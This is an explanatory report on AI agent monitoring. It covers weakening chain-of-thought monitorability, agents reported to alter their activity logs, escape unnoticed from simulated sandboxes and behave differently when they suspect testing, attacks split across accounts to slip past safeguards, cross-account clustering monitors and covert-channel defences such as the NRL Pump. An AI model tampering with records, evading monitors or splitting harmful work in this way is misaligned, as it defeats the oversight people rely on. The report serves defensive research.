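AI developers now use language models to monitor their own agents. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that one advanced AI agent typically reviews another's actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them. AISI began monitoring its own tests in real time after agents in a hacking exercise took sustained action against real people outside their task. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, also tightened the agents' internet access, and was ready to resume most of its testing by October.

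OpenAI relies on monitoring in its *safety cases*, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. But some of its agents have tried to alter their own activity records or weaken the monitoring of internal work, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). The agents' written reasoning remained transparent in these cases, but a monitor that had only the altered records might have missed the attempts. Operators therefore need to keep the records where agents cannot change them.

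An agent's written reasoning, often called its *chain of thought*, can reveal a plan before its actions do. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2026) found that monitors with access to this reasoning outperform those that see only actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. Reading it exposes a plan only if the model needs to write the plan down and does not leave out the incriminating parts.

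In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented the second condition as reassuring. By November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI expected both conditions to weaken, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They found that models with better basic training can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. A model can also become better at controlling what it writes through reinforcement learning, which trains it by rewarding good results, or through training on text from other models.

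### Models that are becoming harder to monitor

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as the degree to which people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how monitorability might decline. AISI then tracked it in tests of new models before their release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published the results on December 2, 2026, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. They found that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

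One test used mathematics problems to measure how much a model can work out without writing anything down. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. A plan that would take a person half an hour to work out might therefore leave no trace in the model's written reasoning, though mathematics problems are only a rough guide to planning.

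AISI also asked models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly instructed to do this, the test does not show how often they would hide something without being told to.

In a third test, AISI had models try to escape simulated sandboxes while monitors saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, which still refused to try in 64 percent of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of runs there.

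The monitor still caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions. AISI considers monitoring useful when misbehaviour is hard to disguise or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

Test results may also be too favourable if models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of runs. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that a monitor was present. An operator therefore cannot assume that a monitor's detection rate in a test will hold in ordinary use or for the next model.

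## Cyberattacks with AI split across sessions and accounts

A monitor that reads an agent's whole record can still miss a plan if no single record contains it. Some attackers already give AI models small tasks in separate sessions or from separate accounts, then combine the results elsewhere. Anthropic and the security firm Cisco Talos have published evidence of this.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

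Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main stages.

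Each task looked legitimate by itself. The attackers' own software kept track of the plan and combined the results, so Claude carried out the tasks without being told their overall purpose. Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because the activity went on for so long. Over the next ten days, it worked out the campaign's extent, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing ways to detect such attacks earlier and to investigate those spread over many accounts.

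The case shows that real attackers split their work and that a provider can sometimes notice, but nobody knows how often providers do, because nobody can count the campaigns that Anthropic missed. Anthropic did not publish how many accounts the group used or how long it had been active before the first alarm. According to CyberScoop, the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the report for leaving little room for outside checks. He noted that it lacked indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other organisations search their own systems for the same attackers. Outsiders therefore depend heavily on the company's figures, one of which was wrong at first. Anthropic gave the peak speed as thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

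### Logs from the attackers' computers

AI programming tools often save prompts on the users' own computers. Cisco Talos collected such logs from attackers' machines, and its *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026) reports that some attackers split risky work over several sessions and files. The clearest example was Hephaestus, an attack toolkit that the firm Oasis Security had analysed, according to Mascellino's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (2026). Hephaestus divided the work among more than a dozen agents, none of which was given the full objective. Its operators broke into several systems, mostly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that the models had objected.

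Attackers often did not need to split their work across sessions or accounts. Many got help just by claiming to have permission, and one whose requests were refused switched to a model without safeguards. The logs therefore do not show that splitting is the main reason safeguards fail.

Talos could study only attackers who left logs behind, and they may be more careless than most. For one attacker, it recovered configuration files and tools but no conversations. In other cases, it could not tell whether someone was a criminal or a security tester with a client's permission. The logs contain the models' replies, which are good evidence that models went along with harmful work. But the logs would not normally show whether a provider later flagged or banned the account, so it is hard to judge from them how well providers monitor such work.

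### When no record holds the plan

Suppose twelve agents in twelve separate accounts each make one of the twelve 900-dollar payments from the first section. A monitor that reads one agent's whole trajectory finds only a single ordinary payment, just as a per-step monitor would. A longer memory doesn't help, because the monitor never reads the records of the other eleven payments.

The pieces may also be spread across more than one company. Pramod and colleagues' formal description of decomposition includes the case where the requests go to different tools and outside agents, so that no single tool or agent has the wider context.

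The pieces of one cyberattack usually share something, such as the system they concern. A monitor can use this to link the pieces if it compares records from different accounts.

### Grouping records by content

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that looks for related records across all users of a service. They also built an attack split over several accounts, which a standard monitor caught about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack.

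The monitor first gives each request, together with the conversation so far, a suspicion score from 0 to 1. Another model turns the same text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The monitor compares this embedding with the average embedding of each existing cluster of records. If the closest cluster is similar enough, the record joins it. Otherwise, the record starts a new cluster. Because records are grouped by content, a cluster can include records from accounts with no visible connection.

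Each cluster keeps a list of its most suspicious records. When a new request joins, the monitor adds up the highest scores on the list. If the total exceeds a limit, a language model reads the new request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to allow it. For example, if the monitor adds the top five scores and the limit is 2, one record with a score of 0.45 doesn't trigger a review, but five of them do because they add up to 2.25. The monitor also triggers a review when a single request is very suspicious but not quite enough to refuse outright. The extra delay is negligible for about 99 percent of traffic.

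The port-scan detector also added up weak evidence, but it used likelihood ratios, which put a limit on false alarms. These suspicion scores provide no such limit, so Brown and colleagues chose their thresholds by testing them on separate data.

The monitor was tested on simulated traffic that mixed harmful conversations with 10 or 100 times as many harmless ones from coding agents and web chats. The harmful conversations came from the researchers' own attack, applied to practice hacking exercises. Both monitors used the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini, as the judge.

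| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks detected | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Grouped records | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Grouped records | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Grouped records | 85.0% | 4.30% |

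Grouping helped, and in the last comparison it halved the false alarms. But the standard monitor also caught more than half of the attacks, so a lot of the pieces must have looked suspicious on their own.

The last two columns are measured differently. An attack counts as detected if the monitor refuses any one of its requests, while the false positive rate is a share of conversations. At a false positive rate of 1.47 percent, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly interrupt 14,700 of them. Real attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred, and Brown and colleagues found that the advantage of grouping shrinks as harmless traffic grows.

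They also report that their monitor caught attacks about 30 percent earlier. This figure partly reflects the higher detection rate, because they counted each missed attack as if it had been detected when it ended.

Six testers then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They found that related records could be split between neighbouring clusters, and that ambiguous old records could stay in a cluster and cause false alarms. Brown and colleagues responded by comparing each request with several related clusters and removing duplicate records. The tests also gave the best evidence for looking across sessions. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, but adding more history from the same conversation stopped helping after a few thousand tokens.

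Brown and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem, because an attacker who works hard enough can still hide the evidence. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about an earlier monitor that tracked requests across conversations.

Grouping by similarity can also miss a plan whose parts don't resemble each other. A burglar might ask one assistant about a museum's floor plan and another about train times on the night of its staff party. Someone who didn't know about the planned burglary would see little connection between the two questions.

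### Sharing verdicts and sharing records

Two monitors can also exchange information, but the result depends on whether they exchange their conclusions or the data behind them. Suppose each has one of the two shares needed to recover a secret in Shamir's scheme, and each reports that it has found nothing. Taking a vote, averaging their scores or using the higher score doesn't help, because neither report contains any information about the secret, but a single monitor with both shares can recover it.

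Exchanging scores can be enough when each piece is weak evidence. Suppose ten accounts each contain a record that is twice as likely to appear in a harmful plan as in harmless work. No single record would justify a flag, but if the records are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

| What the monitors exchange | Ten weak clues | Two secret shares |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | Nothing, since no record reaches the threshold | Nothing |
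| Likelihood ratios | Strong evidence | Nothing |
| Records | Strong evidence | The secret |

Brown and colleagues' monitor uses both approaches. It first adds up scores to find clusters that deserve attention, and only then does a language model read several records together. This reduces how much the model has to read, but if every piece of a plan looks harmless enough, the total score stays below the limit and the model never compares the records.

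### When another monitor helps

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) works out when adding monitors can help an operator catch more attacks. It describes a monitor by its *partition*, which sorts all possible cases into groups whose members the monitor cannot tell apart. A monitor's verdict can depend only on what it observes, so it must give the same verdict on every case in a group.

Several monitors together leave two cases *s* and *s*′ in the same group only if every one of them does:

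*s* ~ *s*′ for the whole set ⇔ *s* ~ᵢ *s*′ for every monitor *i*

Adding a monitor therefore improves the set's ability to distinguish cases exactly when it separates at least one pair of cases that no existing monitor separates.

Suppose one monitor checks whether a payment exceeds 1,000 dollars and another checks whether the supplier is new. Together they sort payments into four groups. A third monitor that looks for large payments to new suppliers adds no information, because the first two already identify that group. A monitor that checks whether the goods arrived helps because it can distinguish two payments of the same size to the same supplier.

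The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, but the result gives operators a useful test. Before paying for another monitor, an operator can try to name a harmful case and a harmless case that only the new monitor would tell apart. Running the same monitor again fails this test because it can average out random variation in the scores but cannot supply missing facts. A more capable model that reads the same records passes only if it notices differences the first one misses. The previous section's judge, which inspected files and accounts, passed because it caught harm that had left no trace in the agent's record.

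The theory assumes that someone combines what the monitors observe, not only their verdicts. In the two-bit XOR example, two monitors that each see one bit could identify every harmful trajectory if their bits were combined, but not if each reported only whether it suspected harm.

Mahran makes a related point about an agent that controls one of the sources its evaluator reads, such as its written reasoning. If the other sources remain accurate, the agent can hide only what none of them reveals. This holds only if the evaluator checks the sources against one another, since otherwise a false account could contradict a reliable log without anyone noticing.

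A partition shows what a set of monitors could distinguish, but not whether they will use the distinction correctly or how many false alarms they will raise. The theory also leaves out memory between cases, so to apply it to a plan spread over ten accounts, an analyst must treat all ten records as a single case.

### Deciding which accounts belong together

One person can control thousands of accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Chinese AI company Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, using a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, about as many as a casual user might make. Moonshot wanted to serve Claude's answers to its customers and collect material for training its own models, but an attacker could use the same kind of network for a cyberattack.

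Banning such accounts one at a time achieves little. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts it had traced to Alibaba, another Chinese company, the traffic moved to a second pool. Anthropic therefore looks for irregular activity and patterns in account metadata to trace the accounts to one organisation and act against all of them. It can also require suspicious users to prove their identity.

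Grouping requests by customer can also mislead. In one case, criminals stole a company's key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so grouping by customer would have pointed to the company they stole from.

Linking works best when attackers reuse their accounts. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) proposes a method for finding accounts that act together, but states that it may fail if the accounts are disposable or impossible to link. Attackers who can easily create accounts can discard each one after a single use.

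A looser rule for linking accounts catches more attackers but also more innocent people. *Connecting The Dots To Combat Collective Fraud* (2021) describes a system that links accounts if they use the same internet address within a short time. This usually works, but neighbours who shop on the same website during a holiday may share an address. Links also form chains, so if account A shares an address with B, and B shares one with C, all three end up in the same group. One mistaken link can therefore join an honest customer to a large fraud ring.

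### Too many possible groups

A monitor could compare every record with every other without knowing which ones came from the same attacker, but it would have to check far more combinations than there are among the steps of a single trajectory. A million conversations contain about 500 billion pairs and more than 160 quadrillion groups of three. Even if only one harmless pair in a billion looked suspicious, the pairs alone would produce about 500 false alarms.

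Clustering makes the search manageable. If the million conversations fall into 1,000 equal clusters, comparing pairs only within clusters leaves about 500 million pairs, a thousandth of the original number. Brown and colleagues' monitor reduces the work further by comparing each new request with the clusters' averages instead of with all earlier records. The drawback is that the monitor never compares two pieces of a plan that fall into unrelated clusters.

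### Privacy

To pool records, a company has to keep them and search across customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. The records can also contain information about people who never used the service. Anthropic found names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of other companies' users in traffic sent to Claude, probably without those users' knowledge. One conversation contained surveillance footage of a particular person. A larger shared archive would expose such people's information to more investigators, and to anyone who broke into it.

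Customers may also find it hard to challenge a refusal based partly on other users' requests, because they cannot see the evidence without seeing those users' records. The refusal can also reveal that someone else has been asking about the same subject, just as refused queries leaked information in statistical databases.

Deleting records quickly protects privacy but destroys evidence that may become meaningful only later. Anthropic argues that providers need some data retention, along with information about accounts and institutions, to offer advanced biological research tools safely. That argument is strongest for a few dangerous subjects and much weaker as a reason to keep every conversation about recipes or homework.

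### Providers that see different parts

Attackers can also split their work among models from different AI companies. Anthropic investigated a network of more than 20 dating apps that passed off AI characters as real people. Over two weeks in April 2026, it found more than 4,700 such characters, which had talked with at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote the characters' messages, another company's model suggested replies for paid workers, and an image model made the profile pictures. Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and no single conversation revealed the business behind it. Anthropic shared its findings with the other AI companies involved.

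The companies can formally make such exchanges through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* explains that its members agreed in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in models, threats and dangerous capabilities. Threat information can include likely attackers and technical traces of their activity. The forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reports that members have exchanged all three kinds of information, under arrangements that protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) describes the three competitors sharing information through the forum to detect attempts to copy their models.

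These exchanges mostly cover threats that somebody has already recognised. If one company identifies an attacker's IP address, the others can search their own records for it. This is a good way to find the rest of a known campaign without giving competitors access to ordinary customers' conversations. But it can't reveal a plan whose pieces looked harmless to every company, because none of them would have anything to report.

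The forum's membership also limits sharing. Meserole (2026), the forum's executive director, listed six members in testimony in June: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum plans to try sharing with other AI companies, but an attacker can also run a freely available model on a private computer, and then no provider has records to share.

### Should companies pool their records?

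The strongest reason for companies to share evidence of attacks is that each may hold evidence that only makes sense alongside another's. Sharing could also be faster than having every company discover the same campaign separately, and it would help small providers that see few attacks. The Frontier Model Forum argues in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that managing severe AI risks requires getting timely information to the people who can act on it.

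Pooling everyone's conversations would go much further than this. It would create a valuable target for spies and make one company's mistake about a customer more likely to affect how other companies treat them. It could also give governments a single place to demand information about what people ask AI systems. The benefits are less certain. Brown and colleagues improved detection by about 11 percentage points at a matched false positive rate, but they simulated only one service and did not test sharing between companies.

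Companies could instead exchange information in stages. They would start with technical traces and short descriptions of suspicious activity, and ask for particular records only after finding a match. This would expose far fewer innocent people than a common archive, and it suits attacks whose pieces leave weak clues. It would still miss a plan whose pieces reveal nothing until combined, because no company would have a reason to make the first request. Finding such a plan would require comparing records that nobody has reason to suspect, and that kind of search intrudes most on honest customers.

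## The Naval Research Laboratory's Pump: slowing a channel that cannot be closed

Even when no monitor can recognise a leak, an operator may be able to slow it. In the early 1990s, researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory designed the Pump, a device for a case where some leakage seemed unavoidable. It passes messages from a less secret computer system to a more secret one and sends back receipts, whose timing can leak secrets.

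### Receipts that carry secrets

Military rules let information flow from a less secret system to a more secret one, but not back. Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, call the two systems Low and High. Suppose Low is a weather station's computer and High is a planning system that needs its reports. If High can't send anything back, Low gets no confirmation that a report arrived. Low can write each report into High's memory anyway, or keep it in its own memory for High to collect. But Low must eventually delete a stored report to make room, possibly before High has read it.

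Ordinary networks solve this with confirmations. The sender keeps a copy of each message until the receiver confirms it, and resends it if no confirmation comes. A per-step monitor that read the confirmations would find the same harmless text every time, but hidden code on High can choose when to send each one. If it confirms one message after 10 milliseconds and the next after 20, hidden code on Low can read the two delays as a 0 and a 1.

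A buffer between the systems helps only while it has room. It stores each message and confirms it immediately, so High's speed doesn't affect when Low gets the confirmation. However, High can stop collecting messages until the buffer is full. Each new message from Low must then wait until High removes an old one, so High controls the timing again.

Let *O* be the time a confirmation takes when nothing delays it. If sending a 0 takes *O* and sending a 1 takes twice as long, the channel's capacity is about 0.69/*O*. Using longer delays as extra signals raises the capacity towards 1/*O*, which Kang and Moskowitz take as the worst case. If *O* is 10 milliseconds, the worst case is 100 bits per second, enough to leak a 64-bit key in under a second.

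The simplest remedy is to confirm messages less often. But reducing this channel to 1 bit per second would mean sending only one confirmation a second, which would limit Low to one message a second.

### How the Pump works

The Pump handles each message as follows:

1. Low sends a message and keeps a copy.
2. The Pump stores the message in a buffer with room for *n* messages, waits for a random time and confirms receipt. Low then deletes its copy.
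3. The Pump passes the message to High.
4. High confirms receipt to the Pump, which deletes the message and notes how long High took.

The Pump uses High's last *m* response times to set the average length of the random wait. The goal is to confirm Low's messages about as fast, on average, as High confirms the Pump's. For example, if High has recently taken 50 milliseconds per message, the Pump's own work takes 5, and the buffer is never full, the random wait averages 45 milliseconds.

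If the Pump confirmed messages faster than High accepts them, Low could fill the buffer and High would regain control of the timing. Slower confirmation would often leave High idle. Matching the two speeds barely slows honest users, because Low cannot keep sending messages faster than High accepts them.

The random waits follow an exponential distribution, so longer waits are increasingly rare, but there is no maximum. If the waits always fell between 0 and 90 milliseconds, High could delay a message for longer than that, and Low would know that High had caused the extra delay.

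Averaging also weakens High's influence. If *m* is 100 and High takes an extra 100 milliseconds over one message, the average wait rises by only 1 millisecond for the next hundred confirmations. The mean of a hundred random waits typically varies by about 4.5 milliseconds, so Low can hardly detect the change. To send a clearer signal, High has to slow down for many messages, which slows the leak.

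Traffic stays reliable because Low still gets a confirmation for every message. If the Pump numbers the messages and keeps its buffer in storage that survives a power failure, it can also recover from a crash. For example, if it crashes after storing a message but before confirming it, Low sends the message again. The Pump recognises the number and confirms the message without storing a second copy.

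The design assumes that malicious code may control both High and Low. Only the Pump itself has to be trustworthy.

### How much can still leak

Kang and Moskowitz considered three ways for High to use what remains of the channel. In the first, High answers *m* messages quickly to lower the average, pauses so that the buffer fills, and then signals through the timing of its next answer. Each signal takes at least 2*m* + 1 times as long as the fastest confirmation. In the second, High keeps signalling after the pause, but the pause has raised the average, so each signal takes at least *m* times as long as the fastest confirmation. In the third, High ignores the buffer and tries to signal by shifting the average.

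They concluded that none of these would beat one bit per *m* confirmation times. If the average covers at least as many messages as the buffer holds, this gives:

capacity without random waits ≤ 1/*O*

capacity with random waits ≤ 1/(*nO*)

When *O* is 10 milliseconds and the buffer holds 100 messages, the limit falls from 100 bits per second to 1. Low can still send up to 100 messages a second if High keeps up.

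The second bound is less certain than Millen's formula for the Secure Xenix channels, which covers every way of using a channel. Kang and Moskowitz derived their bound from particular strategies, and considered a full analysis of the third too complicated. They also counted each signal as one bit. A signal chosen from many delays could carry more, although the random waits would make similar delays hard to tell apart.

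*Characterizing the Efficacy of the NRL Network Pump* (2011) derives an upper bound on the channel's capacity by treating the Pump, in certain situations, as a communication system with feedback. It also describes a way to send information through the Pump that can leak at a steady rate forever if the random waits have a maximum, but gets only a finite number of bits through if they don't.

A real Pump needs a maximum delay, because otherwise a message could wait almost indefinitely for its confirmation. Kang and Moskowitz therefore expected to cut off the longest waits, which means the leak would be slow but would not stop.

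The laboratory kept developing the idea for more than a decade. *A network pump* (Kang, Moskowitz and Lee, 1996) extended it to networks, where the device must also share capacity fairly and withstand attempts to block other users' traffic. *Design and assurance strategy for the NRL Pump* (Kang, Moore and Moskowitz, 1998) made the device the centre of a proposed architecture in which specialised devices separate data at different secrecy levels. By 2005 the laboratory had designed several variants and built the device, but *The Pump* (Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck, 2005) reports difficulties in manufacturing it and getting it certified.

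### Fuzzy time

The Pump protects one known channel. Fuzzy time, the VAX computer's randomized clock, weakens all timing channels together.

Gray's *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* describes such a channel on a computer whose processors share a connection to memory, called a bus. In each millisecond, a program with access to secrets sends a 1 by flooding the bus with requests or a 0 by making none. A program without access reads each bit by measuring how quickly the bus handles its own requests. This channel can carry 1,000 bits per second.

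To prevent this, the VAX's trusted core held back every event that a program could use as a clock, such as the completion of a disk operation, and delivered these events only at irregular ticks, about 20 milliseconds apart on average. The receiver then got about 50 readings a second instead of 1,000. The sender also could not predict the receiver's ticks, so it could not time the start and end of each signal to match them.

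The VAX team wrote programs to exploit the channel and measured a rate below 10 bits per second. Gray points out that this test gives only a lower bound on the capacity, because someone else might write a better program. Trostle (1993) modelled a system with fuzzy time and the VAX's 20-millisecond ticks, and predicted a covert channel of roughly 50 bits per second. Trostle suggested closing or reducing it with changes such as redesigning the scheduler, the software that decides which program runs next.

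The VAX lost 5 to 6 percent of its processing capacity, but Gray notes that nobody had measured the effect on response times. A disk request waits for one tick on the way out, and the reply waits for another on the way back. Fuzzy time is also unsuitable for programs that need an accurate clock, such as those that control machinery.

Gray proposed an alternative for the bus. Every 10 milliseconds, the bus randomly selects either normal sharing or fixed turns. During fixed turns, each processor gets its own time slots whether it needs them or not, so no processor can affect another's speed. If a sender can produce 100 distinguishable signals, the channel's capacity is just under 700 bits per second under constant normal sharing. Capacity is almost proportional to the fraction of time spent in normal sharing, so a limit of 10 bits per second allows normal sharing only about 1.5 percent of the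 time.

This gives the operator a calculated limit instead of a test result, but it can waste much of the bus's capacity. On a four-processor computer, while the processors take fixed turns, a busy one can use only a quarter of that capacity, even if the other three are idle. The method also requires special hardware and doesn't limit other channels.

### Delays, random numbers and decoys

The easier methods in Gligor's guide for Secure Xenix have drawbacks too. Random process numbers hide little if the system has only a few numbers to choose from. Developers often place a delay in code that several operations share, so the delay must be long enough for the fastest channel and slows the others more than necessary.

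Another method is to run decoy programs that interfere with a channel at random, for example by opening and closing files to disturb the inode table. Decoys can reduce a typical channel's capacity by up to about 75 percent. That would still leave the inode table channel with about 12 bits per second, and the decoys take computing power from legitimate programs.

| Method | Effect on the leak | Main drawback |
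|---|---|---|
| The Pump | At most 1/*n* of the original limit, by its designers' estimate | Needs a separate trusted device |
| Fuzzy time | About 50 readings a second instead of 1,000 | No accurate clock for any program |
| Random process numbers | Negligible capacity if there are enough numbers | Suits only channels that use such numbers |
| Delays after failed requests | Any chosen limit, if the delay is long enough | Slows some operations unnecessarily |
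| Decoy programs | Up to about 75% less capacity | Slow down the computer |

Noise can be very expensive when it interferes with the work itself. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, give the example of a database that accepts an update only if every user's program approves. A program with access to secrets can send a 1 by refusing and a 0 by approving. Random refusals would hide this signal, but they would also block honest updates. With 15 users, their formulas give:

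| Chance that each user refuses at random | Leak per attempt | Average attempts for an honest update |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 1 |
| 10% | 0.15 bits | 5 |
| 30% | 0.005 bits | 211 |

The Pump avoids most of this cost because its random waits largely replace time that Low would have spent waiting for High anyway.

Designers still face the same trade-off. *Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen* (Vattikonda, Das and Shacham, 2011) revisited fuzzy time for cloud computing, where customers' programs share hardware. *NetWarden* (2020) describes existing defences against network covert channels as imposing too much overhead for high-speed networks, and adds temporary speed boosts to its own defence to preserve performance.

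### The small message criterion

Capacity measures how fast a channel can carry a long message. Moskowitz and Kang argue that this can be misleading when the secret is short. They describe a noiseless channel on which the first bit takes one tick of a clock, the second takes two, the third takes four, and so on. If a tick lasts one second, the times are:

| Message length | Time to send it |
|---|---|
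| 4 bits | 15 seconds |
| 10 bits | 17 minutes |
| 20 bits | 12 days |
| 30 bits | 34 years |

The average rate for *n* bits is *n*/(2ⁿ − 1) bits per tick. This approaches zero as *n* grows, so the channel's capacity is zero. Yet it delivers any 4-bit message without error in 15 seconds. A channel that sends 100 bits in its first tick and only noise afterwards also has zero capacity, but it could leak a 64-bit key.

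They therefore propose a *small message criterion* alongside capacity. It defines tolerable leakage by the length of the message, the time it takes to get out, and how accurately it arrives. An operator can make the criterion stricter for more sensitive information.

Suppose a commander must keep a one-bit secret for a day: whether an attack will go ahead. The commander might require that nobody can learn it with more than 60 percent accuracy in that time. Suppose also that a channel sends one signal about every 17 minutes, and each signal has a 75 percent chance of being correct. The channel's capacity is about 0.0002 bits per second, roughly 500 times below the rate that developers may ignore under the Orange Book's guideline. Leaking one of Gligor's satellite images through it would take about 350 years. But the first signal already exceeds the commander's 60 percent limit, and repeating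 the answer for about five hours makes it 99 percent reliable.

The criterion makes the operator's requirements explicit, but Moskowitz and Kang do not say what the three limits should be. They argue that the Pump makes it very difficult to send even a small message quickly, but the speed depends on the Pump's settings. If the Pump averages over 100 messages and its fastest confirmation takes 10 milliseconds, Kang and Moskowitz's first strategy needs at least two seconds per signal. That may be slow enough to protect a secret that expires in a second, but not the commander's secret.

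### Should slow channels exist at all?

The five-hour example comes from Proctor and Neumann's *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, which objects to the idea of an acceptable rate. They argue that slowing a leak only postpones the loss of the secret. Even a channel that carries a millionth of a bit per second can leak the answer to a yes-or-no question in about twelve days. They believe most security officers care whether a secret gets out as well as how quickly, so designers should build systems without covert channels.

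Proctor and Neumann trace many channels to the way programs share resources. If a computer gives processor time to whichever program needs it, a program with access to secrets can signal by keeping the processor busy. Fixed shares prevent this but waste any time a program does not use. They describe two less wasteful methods. One lets more secret programs borrow time that less secret ones are not using, provided the less secret programs can reclaim it with no detectable sign that it was borrowed. The other adjusts the shares only in response to something hidden code cannot fake, such as the number of people logged in.

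They doubted that a general-purpose processor could serve several secrecy levels without leaking, so they proposed giving each level its own processors and connecting them through special disk drives that let the more secret processors read less secret data. They sketched a design for such a drive but noted that nobody had yet tried to build one.

Their design gives up the reliable delivery from Low to High that the Pump provides. Low cannot reliably send a message to High unless it learns whether High had room for it. The answer reveals nothing if High always has room, but High must then reserve enough space for every message that Low might send. If Low usually sends 10 messages a minute but might send 1,000, 99 percent of that space is normally empty. Proctor and Neumann accept that this is probably impractical, and say that most applications do not need reliable messages from Low to High.

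Moskowitz and Kang reply that many practical systems do need them. In their example, a payroll program, which is secret, reads employees' work hours, which are less secret. The system should reset the hours to zero for the next week only after the payroll program confirms that it has finished, but the timing of that confirmation can leak information. One design without this channel resets the hours immediately and keeps the old figures for the payroll program to read later. Storage is limited, so the system must eventually delete the old figures without confirmation that the payroll program has read them. Closing the channel can therefore cause someone to be paid for the wrong hours.

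Proctor and Neumann also allow exceptions to their rule. They tolerate a slow channel if the information stops being secret before it can get out, or if exploiting the channel would cost more than the secrets are worth. They reject the second exception in matters of national security, where they consider it foolish to put a price on secrets.

Their objection is strongest for short secrets that stay sensitive for a long time, such as the name of an informant. It is much weaker for large secrets, because a one-gigabyte file would take more than 250 years to leak at 1 bit per second.

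## Model weights and secrets: limiting what an AI system can send out

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, which determine how it behaves. Someone who steals them can run the model on other computers without its developer's safeguards. Weights are larger than almost all other secrets, so an *egress limit*, a cap on how much data may leave a system in a given time, can make stealing them very slow. The same limit may do nothing to protect a secret as small as a password.

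### Why size helps the defender

A model with a trillion 8-bit weights takes up 8 trillion bits, or one terabyte. At 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, sending it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. Sending a 256-bit encryption key at the same rate takes about a quarter of a millisecond.

| Secret | At 1 megabit per second | At 5 kilobits per second | At 1 bit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
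| Model with a trillion weights | 93 days | 51 years | 250,000 years |
| Model with 70 billion weights | 6.5 days | 3.5 years | 18,000 years |
| 256-bit key | 0.26 milliseconds | 51 milliseconds | 4 minutes |
| Yes-or-no answer | 1 microsecond | 0.2 milliseconds | 1 second |

An attacker can steal a model faster by compressing it. Storing each weight at 4 bits instead of 8 halves the time, though the copy may perform slightly worse.

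When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced "preliminary" egress controls, which limit how fast data can leave the secure systems that hold the model's weights. Security systems can block traffic that looks unusually heavy. The controls were among more than 100 security measures, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers other than governments. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time, until even an attacker deep inside its systems would struggle to remove the weights before someone noticed. Its announcement gives no rates, so outsiders cannot work out how long a theft would take. To set the limits, the company also had to find out how data was leaving its systems, much as the Secure Xenix developers had to list their channels before they could slow them.

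The servers that run a model hold its weights and also have to send out replies all day, so a company cannot set the limit on outgoing data below the traffic its customers need.

### Checking replies by recomputing them

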